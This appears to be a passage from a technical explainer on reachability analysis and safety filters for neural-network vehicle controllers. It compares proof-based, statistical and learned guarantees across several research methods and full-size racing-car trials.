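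Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, object that this approach works only for ReLU networks, treats the robot as a point and can produce jerky motion where the vehicle passes from one cell's network to the next. It also needs enough training data that fits the permitted sets. They instead train a single network and penalise any overlap between a cell's reachable set and the unsafe states, splitting cells where the overlap needs finer analysis. If some overlap remains after training, the controller has no safety proof, but the engineer knows where violations may occur and has an upper bound on their size.

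### A proof that a safe command exists

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, November 2025) describes a method that trains a network to follow a planned path. The method starts with a path to the target and works backwards from the end, computing a set of states around each point. From every state in one set, some permitted command takes the vehicle into the next set under every disturbance within the bound. The network then learns to aim for the centre of the next set, with a larger penalty if it would miss the part of the set that leaves room for disturbances.

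The sets prove that a safe command exists at each step, but the network may not output it. Xu and colleagues state that the trained controller has no formal guarantee, and they check it statistically instead. They ran 1,000 simulations from each of three starting regions, using a car with three state variables driving among three obstacles. Every run reached the target safely, and they report 99.9 per cent confidence that a new run will too.

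This figure comes from conformal prediction and is an average over all the sets of test runs that Xu and colleagues might have drawn. A controller that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

Sun and Shoukry's proof covers every starting state in the safe cells and every disturbance included in the reachable sets. The statistical test by Xu and colleagues covers typical runs and assumes random disturbances that are independent from step to step, so it doesn't cover a steady crosswind. But it doesn't need bounds on the network's outputs, which Xu and colleagues consider impractical to compute over many time steps.

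### Overriding commands while driving

A filter can use the table of safe commands left after solving the game for the losing set. In each period, it looks up the vehicle's cell in the table. If the network's command is listed for that cell, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a permitted command, usually the one closest to the network's. At (8, 3), the toy car's filter would replace coasting with braking.

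The safety proof then depends on the table instead of the network, so nobody has to verify the network or know how it works. The motion model, the disturbance bound and the sensors still have to satisfy the proof's assumptions. Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to a filter of this kind built into the controller in advance. The repair has to cover only the states the controller can reach from its starting states, whereas a filter for an arbitrary network needs a safe command for every state in which the vehicle may operate.

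With a value function, the filter computes a number for each state instead of looking up a cell. For the braking car, this number could again be the distance left after stopping, V = d − v²/10, which is 7.9 m at a gap of 20 m and a speed of 11 m/s. If the car coasts for half a second without disturbance, V falls to 2.4 m. A filter that only requires V to stay positive would allow the car to coast here.

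Many filters also limit how quickly V may fall. If V may fall by at most half in half a second, it must stay above 3.95 m, so the filter would replace coasting with a deceleration of about 1.3 m/s². The intervention is gentler, but it overrides a command that was still safe. Spurious edges and wide disturbance bounds also cause unnecessary overrides, because they remove harmless commands from the table.

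### A racing planner that checks its plans

Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, apply a safety check to many possible plans instead of a network's single command. In each control period, their planner generates random sequences of steering and throttle commands. For each sequence, it computes a series of boxes that contain the car's possible motion under every disturbance within the bound. It discards any sequence whose boxes extend off the track and carries out the first command of the best remaining sequence. The method uses neither a graph nor a learned controller.

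They compared it in simulation with a similar planner that checks only the undisturbed motion. Each planner drove 540 runs of three laps, with different starting states, disturbances and driving priorities:

| | Checks undisturbed motion | Checks reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 141 | 26 |
| Finished three laps | 44 | 504 |
| Average lap time in finished runs (s) | 5.97 | 5.52 |

In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car started so close to the edge of the track that probably no command could have kept it safe. Gould and colleagues exclude these starts when they report a reduction in crashes of more than 99 per cent. With all runs included, the reduction is 82 per cent. The simpler planner's remaining 355 runs ended because the car stopped making progress, so its crash count understates how badly it performed.

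Gould and colleagues suspect that the last crash happened because the planner looks only a short time ahead, so a plan that is safe up to its horizon can still end in a losing state. The planner also takes numerical shortcuts, such as checking the track boundaries using only the four corners of each box's position and checking for violations only at discrete times. The theorem about safe plans assumes exact enclosures, so it does not fully cover the program.

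The new planner's safety check improved performance compared with the simpler planner, but a filter based on a precomputed Hamilton-Jacobi value function was faster still. In a simulation with three state variables, the car averaged 1.04 m/s with the filter and 0.98 m/s with the new planner, but computing the value function took more than 38 hours. For a car with six state variables, the computation took more than 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the car using the filter crashed before finishing three laps. On a real 1:28-scale model car, the new planner completed more than 35 laps without a collision.

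### A full-size car at the limit of its grip

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety filter on a full-size electric car. A trained neural network approximates a value function with eight state variables. The network also receives the shape of the track ahead, the road's friction coefficient and the size of the disturbance, so the same network works on different tracks and surfaces. The filter compares 129 possible control inputs and picks the one closest to the driver's that keeps the value high enough. If none qualifies, a learned recovery controller takes over.

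A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor on a dry test surface, but the car's centre of gravity stayed inside in every session, with accelerations of up to about 0.99 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time. It intervened almost constantly when the value was near zero, but only 15 per cent of the time in the safest tenth of the recorded states. Near the boundary, it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

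Sahin and colleagues then replaced the driver with an automatic racing controller and tried three versions of the value function on an oval track. Average lap times ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, a difference of 3.1 per cent. One version was trained without the test track, and its time of 18.08 seconds lay between the other two. This comparison measures how lap time changes when a general value function is used instead of one trained for the track. The trial included no timed laps without a filter, so the filter's own effect on lap time is unknown. In simulation, the racing controller left the corridor in every run without a filter.

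The filter depends heavily on the assumed friction coefficient. In simulation, it kept the car inside the corridor when the assumed coefficient was within about 0.1 of the true one. When the true value was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the car left the corridor in 73 per cent of runs. When the filter assumed 0.52 instead, the car still left in 17 per cent of runs, because overly cautious commands can also take it off course. The real car was tested only with friction errors within the range that was safe in simulation.

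Sahin and colleagues call the value function an "uncertified certificate" because it is a learned approximation. The filter therefore has no safety proof, even for its own vehicle model.

### Certifying the recovery instead of the racing

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that a filter needs an accurate model at the limits of grip, where models are least reliable. They therefore certify only a trusted recovery mode and let the racing controller drive unfiltered until the car has to switch to recovery.

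Berrueta and colleagues compute a tube of states around the recovery mode's reference trajectory. Within this tube, trajectories under the recovery mode draw closer together at a known rate γ. If the car switches to the recovery mode anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the reference after *t* seconds is at most e^{−γt} times the initial distance. At a rate of 0.5 per second, for example, the distance halves within about 1.4 seconds. The car therefore stays in the tube, and a separate check confirms that every state in the tube is safe. A second theorem extends the result to disturbances and model error.

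A monitor predicts when the racing controller would leave the tube and schedules a switch to the recovery mode before then. The racing controller can be an unverified neural network, but the recovery mode needs a good enough model. The switch must also happen before the car leaves the tube, because the theorem does not apply to a car that is already outside it.

Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size autonomous IndyNXT racecar in the rain. The method repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line at the limits of handling.

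### What a successful trial can show

None of the three 2026 vehicle trials tested a graph certificate. The table shows what each method in this section computes and how strong its guarantee is:

| Method | Form of reachability | Graph of cells | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Boxes split along the controller's cells | Small graphs, built where a check fails | Proof for the model |
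| Sun and Shoukry | Successors of cells under sets of formulas | Yes | Proof for the model at each time step |
| Vlantis and colleagues | Successors of cells under one network | No | Bound on the size of violations |
| Xu and colleagues | Backward reachable sets along a path | No | Statistical |
| Gould and colleagues | Boxes computed while driving | No | Proof up to a short horizon, apart from numerical shortcuts |
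| Sahin and colleagues | Learned value function | No | None proved |
| Berrueta and colleagues | Tube around a recovery trajectory | No | Proof for the recovery mode |

A successful trial can't confirm a proof about every disturbance within a bound, because the vehicle meets only some of them. A short trial is also weak statistical evidence. If the laps were independent, 35 laps without a collision would be compatible with a collision in about 8 per cent of laps, at 95 per cent confidence. But if a certified vehicle crashes while every measured disturbance and sensor error is within its bound, either the model or the program that checked the proof must be wrong.

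Engineers can also use a trial to test the proof's assumptions, but only if they measure more than whether the vehicle stayed safe. The full-size electric car never left its corridor, yet its recorded accelerations differed from the model's limits by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. For the braking car, an error of that size would reduce a deceleration of 5 m/s² to 1.8 m/s², so stopping from 11 m/s would take 33.6 metres instead of 12.1.
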